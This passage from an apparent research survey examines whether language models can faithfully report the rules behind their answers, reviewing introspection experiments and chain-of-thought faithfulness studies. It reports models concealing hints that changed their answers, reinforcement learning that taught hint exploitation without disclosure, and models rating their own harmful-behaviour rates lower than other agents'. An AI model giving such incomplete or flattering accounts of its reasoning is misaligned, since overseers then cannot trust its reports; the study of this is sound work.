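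Bozoukov and colleagues tested how small a change to the model could produce such answers. They used adapters, which are small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay fixed. They compared adapters throughout the network with the smallest possible adapter at one layer. They also tried a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the trained behaviour.

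| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Target word "ring" | Target word "spring" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapters at all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Smallest adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Trained steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The one-layer results come from the best layer in each case, so they are slightly inflated. Still, one vector was enough to make a model describe itself as taking risks. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were unrelated, and using one in place of the other produced matching answers only 10% to 22% of the time.

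*Emergent Introspective Awareness* discusses a similar result by Wang and colleagues and takes it as a sign that an introspective mechanism is partly responsible. A simpler explanation is that the vector pushes the model towards anything associated with risk. One test question was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", with a one-word answer. The same push could produce both the risky choices and the word "risk", without the model using any information about how it chooses. Its answer would still be true and useful for prediction. But a rule such as "six or more words" has no obvious association of this kind, so the same mechanism might not produce a correct report of it.

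An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness* also describes, is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for several attributes. The models could report these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Random weights aren't a general attitude, and the models couldn't have worked them out from common sense.

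Self-descriptions can also change as behaviour changes. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models first on data known to make models behave harmfully, then on data that reverses the effect. After the first stage, the models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model rated itself, and more harmful than they rated themselves after the second stage. But Anthropic's alignment researchers say current models' self-reports are often unreliable, and have developed adapters that train models to report what they learned in fine-tuning.

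### Compliance up, reports down

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) found the opposite pattern. He trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version was trained on recipes in which a program had replaced these ingredients. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that increased with the number of the five ingredients it left out. Neither kind of training included a statement of the ban.

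| | Untrained | Trained on edited recipes | Trained by reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it lists as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Includes at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Agarwal had expected the reward to preserve more of the model's ability to report the ban, but it preserved less. The last row suggests that both versions failed because they had mostly learned not to produce the word "garlic" or the names of the other four ingredients, rather than learning "I avoid garlic, though other cooks use it". A model can't list the ingredients it avoids without naming them. Adding 20 questions and answers that spelled out the ban, about 2% of the training data, left the score at 0.16.

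The trained models had a ban and hardly ever listed the ingredients it covered. This matters more than the fall from 0.48, because the untrained model had no ban to report. Its score only measures how readily it named common ingredients as ones it would leave out.

Agarwal concludes that the failure is specific to listing, because the model did better when he asked it directly what it would personally use. Its answer correctly predicted 87.8% of the time whether each ingredient would appear in its recipe, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. But naming the ingredients of a dish is close to writing the recipe, so the answer and the recipe could match through habit alone. The model in this comparison left out garlic only 19% of the time, so it can't be one that leaves out all five ingredients in 90% of its recipes. The 87.8% may therefore not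 describe a model that had learned the ban.

### Why the results differ

Training on risky choices makes words about risk more likely, which helps a model describe itself correctly. Training on recipes without garlic makes the word "garlic" less likely, which makes an accurate self-description harder. The True and False labels in ArticulateRules probably have neither effect. This difference could explain why a 9-billion-parameter model described its preference for risk every time, while an 8-billion-parameter model could hardly list its banned ingredients.

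The questions also require different amounts of detail. "Risk" fully answers one of the questions from Bozoukov and colleagues, but "contains 'sharp'" is wrong if the rule is "ends with 'sharp'". Lists are harder still. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), which isn't about models' own rules, compared how well models judge whether items are acceptable with how well they list the acceptable ones. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 did 26 percentage points worse at listing than at judging on one type of task, and Anthropic's Opus did 8 points worse. Some of the trouble with the banned ingredients may therefore come from the difficulty of listing in general.

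The amount and kind of training may matter too. Treutlein and colleagues used 96,000 documents for their functions, and each function had a name that the model could connect with a definition. The fine-tuned GPT-3 was trained on about 800 examples with only two possible answers, which carry much less information about the rule. GPT-3 was also a weaker model, and Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two.

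A model that could state its rule might not do so without being asked. *Do models say what they learn?* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned through reinforcement learning to approve loans based on a single attribute, for example by approving every Canadian applicant. Its written reasoning rarely gave that attribute as a factor. This doesn't show what the model would have answered if asked directly which applicants it favoured.

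The functions and the ArticulateRules strings are the closest comparisons for a rule like "contains 'lizard'" or "six or more words", because they also require an exact condition. Models that correctly call themselves risk-seeking are weaker evidence that a model could report such a rule.

### A report or a likely continuation

Sherburn and colleagues warn that even a perfect score on ArticulateRules wouldn't prove that a model was reporting on its own process. The model might instead give the rule that is the most likely continuation of the text or, in the multiple-choice task, pick the description that most resembles the examples. They consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for faithful self-explanation.

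The wording of their question makes this concern more serious. They ask for the most likely pattern "being used to label the inputs above" and don't mention how the model itself classifies. GPT-4 could answer correctly by working out which rule fits the 64 strings. Because only one simple rule fits, that answer would be the same as a true report of how it classifies.

If the examples are not in the prompt, a model can't read the answer from them. But a fine-tuned model may have learned what its training data were like, and may describe the data when asked about its behaviour. After successful training, a description of the data will usually fit the behaviour too.

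Sherburn and colleagues suggest checking whether the parts of the model that produce the label also contribute to the explanation. With an ambiguous training set, researchers can also compare the model's answer with the guess of someone who sees only the examples.

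## How to tell a self-report from a guess based on the examples

When a model names the only simple rule that fits its examples, as GPT-4 often did on ArticulateRules, it may just have inferred the rule from those examples, as any careful reader could.

Ambiguous examples are more informative. Someone who reads the eight lizard strings can't tell whether a particular model labels new strings by keyword or by length, because both rules fit. If the model nevertheless names the rule it applies, it may be using information about itself that the examples don't contain.

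It may also just be guessing well. Most people would probably notice "lizard" in the eight strings before they thought to count words. The *plausible rule* is the candidate rule that people who see the strings name most often. If the model happens to apply that rule, an observer will guess right, and the model can guess right in the same way without any self-knowledge.

### A model that guesses can agree with itself

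A model's guess about its own rule has an advantage over an outside observer's. Suppose a model's inductive bias favours keywords over lengths. It will sort by "lizard", and when someone asks for the rule, the same bias will lead it to answer "lizard". The answer doesn't depend on how the model sorted, so it would be the same if somebody else had assigned the labels.

A model might apply the keyword rule in 80 of 100 runs and the length rule in the other 20, but always say that it looks for "lizard". Its statement would match its behaviour in 80% of runs even though it has no self-knowledge. Scoring the two kinds of run separately reveals this, because the model is right in 100% of the keyword runs and 0% of the length runs, for a balanced average of 50%. The table compares this way of answering with others.

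| How the model answers | Right in the 80 keyword runs | Right in the 20 length runs | Right in all 100 runs | Balanced average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always states the keyword rule | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| States the keyword rule in a random 80% of runs | 80% | 20% | 68% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Knows its rule half the time, otherwise states the keyword rule | 100% | 50% | 90% | 75% |
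| Always knows its rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows all average 50% for the same reason. If the statement doesn't depend on the applied rule, the model states the keyword rule with the same probability $q$ in both kinds of run. It is then right in a share $q$ of the keyword runs and $1-q$ of the length runs, so the balanced average is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

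whatever $q$ is.

The informative runs are those in which the model applies the less plausible rule, because a model that always guesses the more plausible rule would report the wrong one. These runs may be rare. In 50 runs of this model, only about 10 would follow the length rule. If it correctly reported length in 7 of those 10, a 95% interval for the true share of correct reports would run from about 35% to 93%. It therefore helps to use examples where the model often applies the less plausible rule, such as prompts in which the correct option is always (A).

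Even the balanced average can mislead if the examples differ between runs. Allen and colleagues found that models relied more on shape when a description mentioned shape before colour. Suppose half of the prompts draw attention to length, so that the model sorts by length and guesses "length", while the other half do the same for the keyword. The balanced average would be 100% without any self-knowledge. To rule this out, an experimenter can measure the *observer baseline*, which is how often someone who sees each prompt but not the model's answers to the probes guesses the applied rule.

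### People explaining their own choices

Psychologists faced the same problem with people. In "Telling more than we can know" (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. According to the summary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), they thought people may instead infer their explanations from the context and general beliefs about how decisions are made. In their best-known example, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

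Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who knew a situation only from a description gave much the same reasons for the behaviour as the participants did. So the participants could have produced their explanations without any special knowledge of their own minds.

When participants give the same reasons as observers, this doesn't prove that the participants were guessing. Someone who drinks water because they are thirsty gives the reason any observer would give, and may still know it directly. Nisbett and Wilson's argument depends on cases where participants and observers agreed on a reason and were both wrong. These correspond to the runs in which a model sorts by length but says its rule is "lizard".

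Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the tests set an unreasonable standard. Many of the experiments showed different groups different versions of a situation and compared the groups' averages. Each participant saw only one version and could hardly know what effect the other would have had. Disambiguating probes avoid this problem because the same model labels both short strings with "lizard" and long strings without it.

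*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes another reply, which separates reports of what people attended to during a task from explanations that require further inference, such as why they made a decision. People may accurately report what they attended to without knowing how it led to their decision. Similarly, a reasoning model that writes "nine words" before each label can later report that it counted words, but this doesn't establish that the count determined the label.

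How convincing an explanation sounds doesn't help you tell whether it is a self-report or a guess. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. The researchers later compared these explanations with explanations of genuine choices and found few systematic differences.

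### When a "wrong" answer is another rule that fits

A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a correct self-report. In experiments on implicit learning, people study strings of letters that follow a hidden grammar, then judge whether new strings follow it. They do better than chance but usually can't state the grammar, so many researchers concluded that the learning was unconscious.

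Dulany, Carlson and Dewey challenged this conclusion in 1984. Participants might have learned simpler rules, for example about which letters appear together, that agree with the grammar on many strings. The researchers asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it grammatical or ungrammatical. The rules implied by these marks could account for how accurately the participants judged the strings. So people who seemed unaware of the grammar may have correctly reported the rules they were using. In 1994, Shanks and St. John argued that, in general, researchers must show that they asked about the information that produced the performance before calling people unaware.

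Suppose a model reports that it looks for animals in the lizard strings. An experimenter who accepts only "keyword" or "length" as an answer would mark this report wrong, even though it may be accurate.

A stated rule should therefore be scored by how well it predicts the model's labels. Loo and colleagues did this by turning GPT-4's stated rules into short programs. GPT-3.5 drafted the programs, and the researchers corrected them by hand for all of the simpler rules and a sample of the others. They could then check whether a rule predicted GPT-4's labels even if it wasn't the true rule. With an ambiguous set, the experimenter may have to write new probes after the model states its rule, since nobody can anticipate every rule a model might state.

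### Choosing an observer

A person is a convenient observer but may have different biases from the model. If people guess "lizard" and the model correctly outputs "length", its answer may be a self-report, or the model may just be more likely than people to guess length from the examples. A better observer would share the model's biases or have a chance to learn them.

*Looking Inward* (2024) describes an experiment of the second kind. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to predict its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples to predict the Llama model's behaviour. The Llama model predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, and every other model they tested showed the same advantage.

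This suggests that models have *privileged access*, information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. But a model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself more than any other model does. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites an earlier study of judgments about language in which similarity between models largely explained such an advantage.

Other comparisons have given mixed results:

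- For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on data about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. Each model learned about itself and about the other. Training on the other model's behaviour worked just as well as training on its own.
- *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets out a test in which models judge whether a sentence was generated at a low or high *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that models predicted their own temperature no better than that of other models.
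- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found an advantage in how much data a model needs. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance at describing its own internal features, depending on the measure. Qwen, which learned to describe Llama's features, reached 24% to 66% of its own final performance.
- Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation consistently helped more in predicting what it would do next, even when the other model was stronger.

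*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

An observer also needs the same information as the model. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models' descriptions of themselves initially seemed much better than other models' descriptions of them, with a fidelity (how well a description preserved the model's choices) of 0.904 compared with 0.771. But the two kinds of description were based on different information and different prompts. When both were based on the same record of choices, the scores were 0.852 and 0.846. The record explained most of what had looked like self-knowledge, although the original self-descriptions still scored highest.

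When a prompt's examples are ambiguous, a good observer is a fresh copy of the same model, because it has the same biases. The experimenter shows it the eight strings and asks which rule another system would use to label new ones. The first copy's reports are evidence of self-knowledge only if they are more accurate than these guesses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that most observers in earlier studies either read the model's input or were the same model answering in the third person.

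The fresh copy might work out how it would label "the lizard hid" and infer a rule from that, rather than guess from the strings alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses such *self-simulation* as an alternative explanation for successful self-prediction. Self-simulation uses the model's own tendencies, which outsiders lack, but doesn't require the model to represent how it reaches its answers. So if the model and its copy do equally well, both may still be using information about themselves. In the experiments that the paper covers, though, the input was often all that a predictor needed. A simple classifier that used only a numerical encoding of the input did as well as the models.

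### Asking without the examples

An experimenter can fine-tune a model to apply the less plausible rule, then ask about the rule without showing any examples. For instance, the experimenter can train one copy of a model to sort strings by length and another to sort them by keyword, then ask both the same question about how they classify strings. An observer who sees only the question would have to guess the same rule for both copies. If each copy names its own rule, the information must come from its weights.

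Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with random decision weights has this structure. *Can LLMs Introspect?* explains that it prevents guessing because each simulated decision-maker's five weights were drawn at random between −100 and 100 and never appeared in the training data. The model trained on 5,000 choices based on those weights.

Even so, a fine-tuned model may describe its training data instead of its behaviour. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that someone checking a model for problems often already has the training data, so a report is useful only if it adds to what the data shows. The study distinguishes narrow reports, such as one that mentions a poisonous plant guide, from broad ones, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". The broad reports described how the model's behaviour had spread beyond its training examples.

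*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers evidence that is harder to explain by memory of the training data. The researchers trained models on a fixed set of correct explanations of the models' own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, so the explanations gradually became out of date. The models still described their current behaviour better than the fixed explanations did.

Random seeds could provide a similar test for candidate rules. Li and colleagues found that small networks trained on the same ambiguous data could learn different rules depending on the seed. Suppose the same were true of a language model fine-tuned on the lizard strings. Every copy would have seen the same examples, so even perfect recall of them wouldn't reveal which copies sort by length. If the copies that sort by length said so, and the others said "lizard", they would be reporting something about themselves.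 It is unknown whether current models vary enough between seeds for this to work.

Models don't seem to have much of an advantage over other models in predicting how they will generalize from training. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether fine-tuning them on one trait would increase, decrease or not change another. For example, training a model to claim that it is sentient often made it more power-seeking. The models got the direction right 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 64% using the same predictions for all three models, so without relying on anything specific to each one. But it is probably a much stronger reasoner, and its 64% comes from one of the best of several prompts, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the three models had some self-knowledge.

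### Order, context and answer options

When the examples are in the prompt, the model's stated rule can match its probe labels without self-knowledge. How this can happen depends on whether the model labels the probes and states its rule in the same conversation.

| Arrangement | Another reason why the report may match |
| --- | --- |
| Label the probes, then state the rule | The model can infer the rule from its own labels, as any reader could |
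| State the rule, then label the probes | The model can follow the rule it has just written |
| Do each in a separate conversation with the same examples | The same bias can determine both answers |
| Fine-tune, then do each in a separate conversation without examples | The model can describe its training data |

Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule first, and over 95% of the labels it then gave agreed with that rule. The stated rules fit fewer of the labels GPT-4 had already seen, on average 90.1% for the simpler rules and 76.6% for rules that compare objects. So GPT-4 often stated rules that didn't fit all the examples, then labelled new objects in line with them. Loo and colleagues took the high agreement as evidence that GPT-4 used its stated rules, or that both answers came from a common representation. Asking for the rule and the labels in both orders would help test this, since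 agreement that depends on writing the rule first would disappear when the labels come first.

Separate conversations prevent the model from copying its earlier answer. But if the model picks a rule at random in each conversation, its report in one can't show which rule it will apply in another, and the most accurate answer would be something like "usually by the keyword". An experimenter should therefore repeat the same prompt several times to see how often the applied rule changes before treating a mismatch as a false report.

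A multiple-choice question should also include "both properties required" and "either property enough". If the only choices are keyword and length, a model that requires both has no correct answer. All four options fit the lizard examples, so the model can't eliminate any by checking the strings. With four options, a model whose answers don't depend on the rule it applies will be right 25% of the time on average, if the runs for each rule are given equal total weight. A "none of these" option would cover rules the experimenter hasn't considered, and changing the order of the options would reveal a tendency to choose the first.

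### What models state when many rules fit

To find out which rule is plausible, an experimenter has to ask observers. The experimenter can't safely assume that they will name the simplest rule, because models don't always state the simplest explanation.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models observations with many possible explanations and counted how many each model found. In one task, the models proposed networks of causes and effects. When 160 networks fit the observations, all the answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were valid, but each model found only 58% to 72% of the possible networks because it repeated itself.

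In another task, models had to write logical expressions that relate two yes-or-no inputs to an output. In the hardest version, 96% to 100% of each model's valid answers used at most three logical operators, and no model found any of the valid expressions with four or five operators. When a single observation left 40 valid expressions, GPT-4o listed nine of them and wrote that the list was complete.

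These results show a strong preference for short expressions, but not necessarily a failure to consider different rules. Two yes-or-no inputs allow only $2^4 = 16$ different rules, and one observation leaves eight. Many of the 40 expressions must therefore agree with one another on every input, and no probe could distinguish those.

Chen and colleagues also explain why sampling more answers may not reveal the rarer ones. If a model states a rule with probability $p$, the chance that the rule appears at least once in $N$ independent answers is

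$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a model states a rule 1% of the time, the chance that it states the rule at least once in 20 answers is only 18%. So a model that never answers "length" in 20 attempts may still be able to give that answer, and may even apply the length rule more often than it states it.

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether models give the simplest explanation of a set of facts. They invented worlds with categories such as "wumpus", hid some facts about them, and asked models to supply what was missing. All seven models did well in the simplest worlds with one missing fact. In the most complex worlds with several missing facts, every model explained all the observations at least 20% of the time but very rarely gave the simplest explanation. Models sometimes repeated an observation as its own explanation, or added "all cats are hairy" when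 "all mammals are hairy" already covered it. GPT-5.4 did better than older models, but it also often explained the observations without giving the simplest explanation.

Chen and colleagues measure simplicity by counting parts, such as the operators in an expression, while Sun and Saparov measure it by whether a few general facts explain many observations. A model can prefer short statements and still miss the one general statement that would replace several of them. Neither study tested which rule a model applies, so neither can show whether a model's statements match its behaviour.

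### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

A model might answer questions about itself from a general idea of what AI assistants do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with 12 models on nine behavioural evaluations. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. The models predicted their own rates, and the researchers compared these predictions with several alternatives. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

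| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Model on itself, with its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with the same results | 0.28 |
| Model on itself, with the actual test questions | 0.24 |
| Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves | 0.35 |

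Asking models about themselves never did better than the alternatives. The 0.35 slightly overstates the case, because averaging many models' answers removes some random error. A more direct test compares how well each model's answers fit its own behaviour and other models' behaviour. The correlation was 0.27 for its own behaviour and 0.25 for other models', so the answers were hardly specific to the model that gave them.

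The models had some distinctive behaviour to report. For example, in evaluations where an AI agent had to follow a company's policy, they differed considerably in when they broke it. But in evaluations where most models behaved alike, a prediction about assistants in general was bound to do nearly as well as a self-prediction. Blandfort and Pawar also found that a model's answers added a little information beyond what other models' behaviour predicted, although they note that this could come from reading the test questions well.

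On evaluations of harmful behaviour, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a capable AI agent in general. Such a bias could also affect the rules that models state. A model that favours one group of job applicants might say that it goes by qualifications because observers would find that plausible and it sounds better. The lizard strings are a cleaner test because neither rule is more flattering than the other.

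Training models on records of their own behaviour helped them predict it, but only for the kind of question they had trained on. The training also changed the behaviour, so a model might accurately describe what it used to do rather than what it does now. Larger models were no better at describing themselves, although the results were too uncertain to rule out a small improvement.

These results seem to conflict with Mayne and colleagues' finding that a model's own explanations are more useful than another model's. However, Mayne and colleagues asked about a single answer the model had just given, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent a property of one answer internally while producing it, but that no single computation contains the rate across many situations. If so, a question about the rule a model is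 using on the strings in front of it may be easier for the model to answer than the questions in *Strangers to Themselves*.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to combine all the necessary parts: ambiguous examples, probes that identify the applied rule, a question about that rule, and an observer who sees the same examples.

The experiment by Loo and colleagues comes closest. The early examples shown to GPT-4 often fit several rules, and the researchers compared the rule it stated with the labels it gave next. But they didn't design the examples to keep fitting two rules equally well, and they had no observer. Tamkin and colleagues used two competing features but asked about the rule only after the examples had eliminated one.

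*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses prompts in which all but one of the examples fit two rules. In one task, the label could depend on whether the main verb ends in "-ing" or on whether the sentence begins with "The", and only one example shows which rule is right. The researchers tested whether attribution methods could find that example when the model had used it correctly. They didn't ask the model to identify it, and doing so would be a weak test of self-knowledge, because any careful reader could find the example too.

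A basic version of the missing experiment needs no access to a model's weights. The experimenter gives a model an ambiguous prompt, has it label enough probes of each type to identify the rule it applies, and asks it about the rule before the probes, after them, and in separate conversations. A fresh copy of the model gets the same examples and guesses the rule. Comparing the model's reports with the copy's guesses matters most when the model applies the less plausible rule.

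## Explanations given when the examples contain an unmentioned shortcut

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) describes an experiment similar to the missing one. Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after worked examples. In one condition, they ordered the options so that the correct answer to every worked example was (A). The model then wrote out its reasoning about a new question (a *chain of thought*) before choosing an option. The examples fit both "solve the question" and "answer (A)", so any new question whose correct answer isn't (A) is a probe that separates the two rules.

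The study also used other cues, such as an answer suggested in the prompt. According to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), these cues influenced the answers of models from the time of the study, such as GPT-3.5, and the models gave reasoning for those answers that didn't mention the cues.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested newer models with the always-(A) examples, reusing some of the earlier questions. They compared each model's accuracy when the cue pointed to the right answer with its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one, then read the reasoning in cases where the cue had changed the answer. Reasoning models mentioned two more visible kinds of cue, one of which was a mark next to the correct option, more often than other models did. Both groups rarely mentioned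 the always-(A) pattern.

### How close this is to an ambiguous training set

The always-(A) examples meet the formal definition, but the two rules differ in source and difficulty. A model would try to solve the question even without examples, whereas only the examples suggest "answer (A)". Answering (A) is also easy, while a hard question may be beyond the model's ability, so a fall in accuracy may show what the model does when it can't solve the question rather than which rule it prefers.

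Unlike the lizard strings, the row of (A)s is also evidence about which answer is correct. If each question's four options were in random order, ten correct answers in a row would all be (A) only about once in a million times ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$). A reader who notices this might conclude that the prompt's writer puts the right answer first. (A) is then a sensible guess, so following the pattern doesn't really conflict with trying to get the question right.

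The explanation also differs from the one in the lizard experiment, where the model answers a question about how it classifies. Here the model explains a single answer before giving it, without being asked about a rule. The pattern may therefore affect the answer by first affecting the reasoning. A model biased towards (A) might look for arguments for (A), find some, and choose (A) because of them. Its explanation would describe those arguments accurately but leave out why it looked for them.

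A shortcut that appears in only a few examples may have no effect. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro three worked medical questions that all had the answer (B), followed by one of 100 test questions. When (B) was wrong, the models chose it only 1% to 2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary examples. None of their explanations mentioned position, but position had hardly influenced their answers. Three (B)s are also weak evidence of a pattern, since with four options they would occur by chance once in 64 times. When the prompt instead stated that a particular wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned this hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did.

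### Black squares and a professor

Chua and Evans tested three reasoning models on MMLU exam questions. One of their cues is close to an ambiguous training set. The prompt began with easy questions that had a black square next to each correct option, so the examples fit both "solve the question" and "choose the marked option". The final question had a square next to an option that might be wrong. Another cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor had chosen a certain answer.

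They looked only at cases where the model switched to the suggested option, then had GPT-4o judge whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the cue's influence. To count, the reasoning had to indicate that the cue had changed the answer, not just repeat the cue's words.

| Model | Switched to marked option | Of those, acknowledged the square | Switched to professor's option | Of those, acknowledged the professor |
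| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.9% | 25.2% | 18.7% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 21.6% | 35.0% | 8.1% | 68.2% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 15.8% | 17.1% | 15.4% | 46.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (not a reasoning model) | 43.5% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 15.2% | 1.1% | 7.0% | 2.4% |

The reasoning models acknowledged both cues far more often, but still did not mention the square in most of the answers it had apparently changed. DeepSeek-R1 also switched answers 1.3% of the time when the harmless phrase "Please answer this question:" was added, so up to a tenth of its switches to the marked option might have happened without the square.

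Longer reasoning covers more details, so the models might have cited the square as an influence whether or not it affected their answers. To check this, Chua and Evans also judged answers that had not changed. Their figures imply that DeepSeek-R1 cited the square as an influence in only about 1% of those answers, compared with 25% of the answers that had switched. The other two reasoning models showed a similar contrast. With the professor, however, the Gemini model cited an influence in roughly 14% of unchanged answers.

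So a model's mentions of the square are evidence of when the square affected its answer. An observer who saw only the prompt couldn't tell which questions would produce a switch. But the model writes its reasoning before its answer, so it may just be following what it has written, as when it states a rule before it labels the probes.

Some of the acknowledgements raise doubts about whether the square was a shortcut at all. In one, the Gemini model concluded that the user wanted it to follow the format of the examples, so it chose the marked option even though its own calculation favoured another. That is a reasonable reading of the prompt, because the examples didn't show that the experimenters intended the model to solve the question.

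### A rule that the model follows some of the time

DeepSeek-R1 differs from a model that always sorts by length but claims to look for "lizard". It switched to the marked option on about one question in eight, and it usually answers such questions correctly when there is no cue. "Solve the question" therefore predicts its answers much better than "choose the marked option" does, so it counts as the rule the model applies.

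If someone asked DeepSeek-R1 for the rule behind all its answers, the best short reply would be "I solve the question". That would be misleading only about the one-eighth of its answers that the square had changed. A fuller reply would be "I usually solve the question, but sometimes I take the marked option". The studies of cues instead test whether the explanation of each changed answer is complete, and a model can fail that test while describing its general behaviour correctly.

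A cue may also act gradually. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint can change how often a model gives each answer, even when the model's reasoning never mentions the hint. It raises the possibility that a slight bias builds up over many steps of reasoning. If so, there may be no single sentence in which the model decides to follow the hint, and no obvious place to mention it.

### Twelve open models and three scorers

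Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The Anthropic study also looked at reinforcement learning that made models exploit hints more often. The models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so training can teach a model to use a shortcut without teaching it to mention it.

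Young tried similar hints on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each kind of hint. For a given question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the hint made the model switch to that answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

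The sixth hint was meant to test position, but it provides little evidence about the always-(A) condition. It moved the wrong answer to (A) in the question itself, apparently without worked examples to establish a pattern. The models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. Some models in Chua and Evans's experiments switched at least as often after a harmless phrase. Young didn't score these explanations with the Sonnet judge.

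The acknowledgement rates also depend heavily on who or what does the scoring. In a companion paper, Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three scorers to the same 10,276 cases:

- A program that searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" counted 74.4% as acknowledgements.
- The same program, with three language models voting on the cases it missed, counted 82.6%.
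- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, counted 69.7%.

The gap was much larger for some hints than for others.

| Hint | Phrase search plus three models | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone obtained the answer through unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Data attached to the question contains the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
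| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |

(Young also gives rates for the phrase search alone on each hint, but these average about 82%, which conflicts with the overall figure of 74.4%.)

With the professor hint, the phrase search accepted 883 explanations that Claude rejected, and Claude accepted only two that the phrase search rejected. In a typical explanation of the first kind, the model wrote that the professor had suggested B, analysed the question, and reported that it had also arrived at B. The phrase search counted this as an acknowledgement because it mentioned the professor, but Claude rejected it because the model presented its conclusion as independent.

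The choice of scorer changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the second scorer, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude's scoring, with 68.3%. Young had no human labels and doesn't claim that any of the scorers is correct. Claude's criterion is more relevant to which rule a model states, because a model can mention a professor without claiming to follow the professor. But Claude's scoring also relies only on the text, so it can't confirm whether the model worked out the answer independently.

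This makes comparing studies risky. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the Anthropic study, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the scorer. Young's hints were also more explicit, and the model may have been updated between the two studies.

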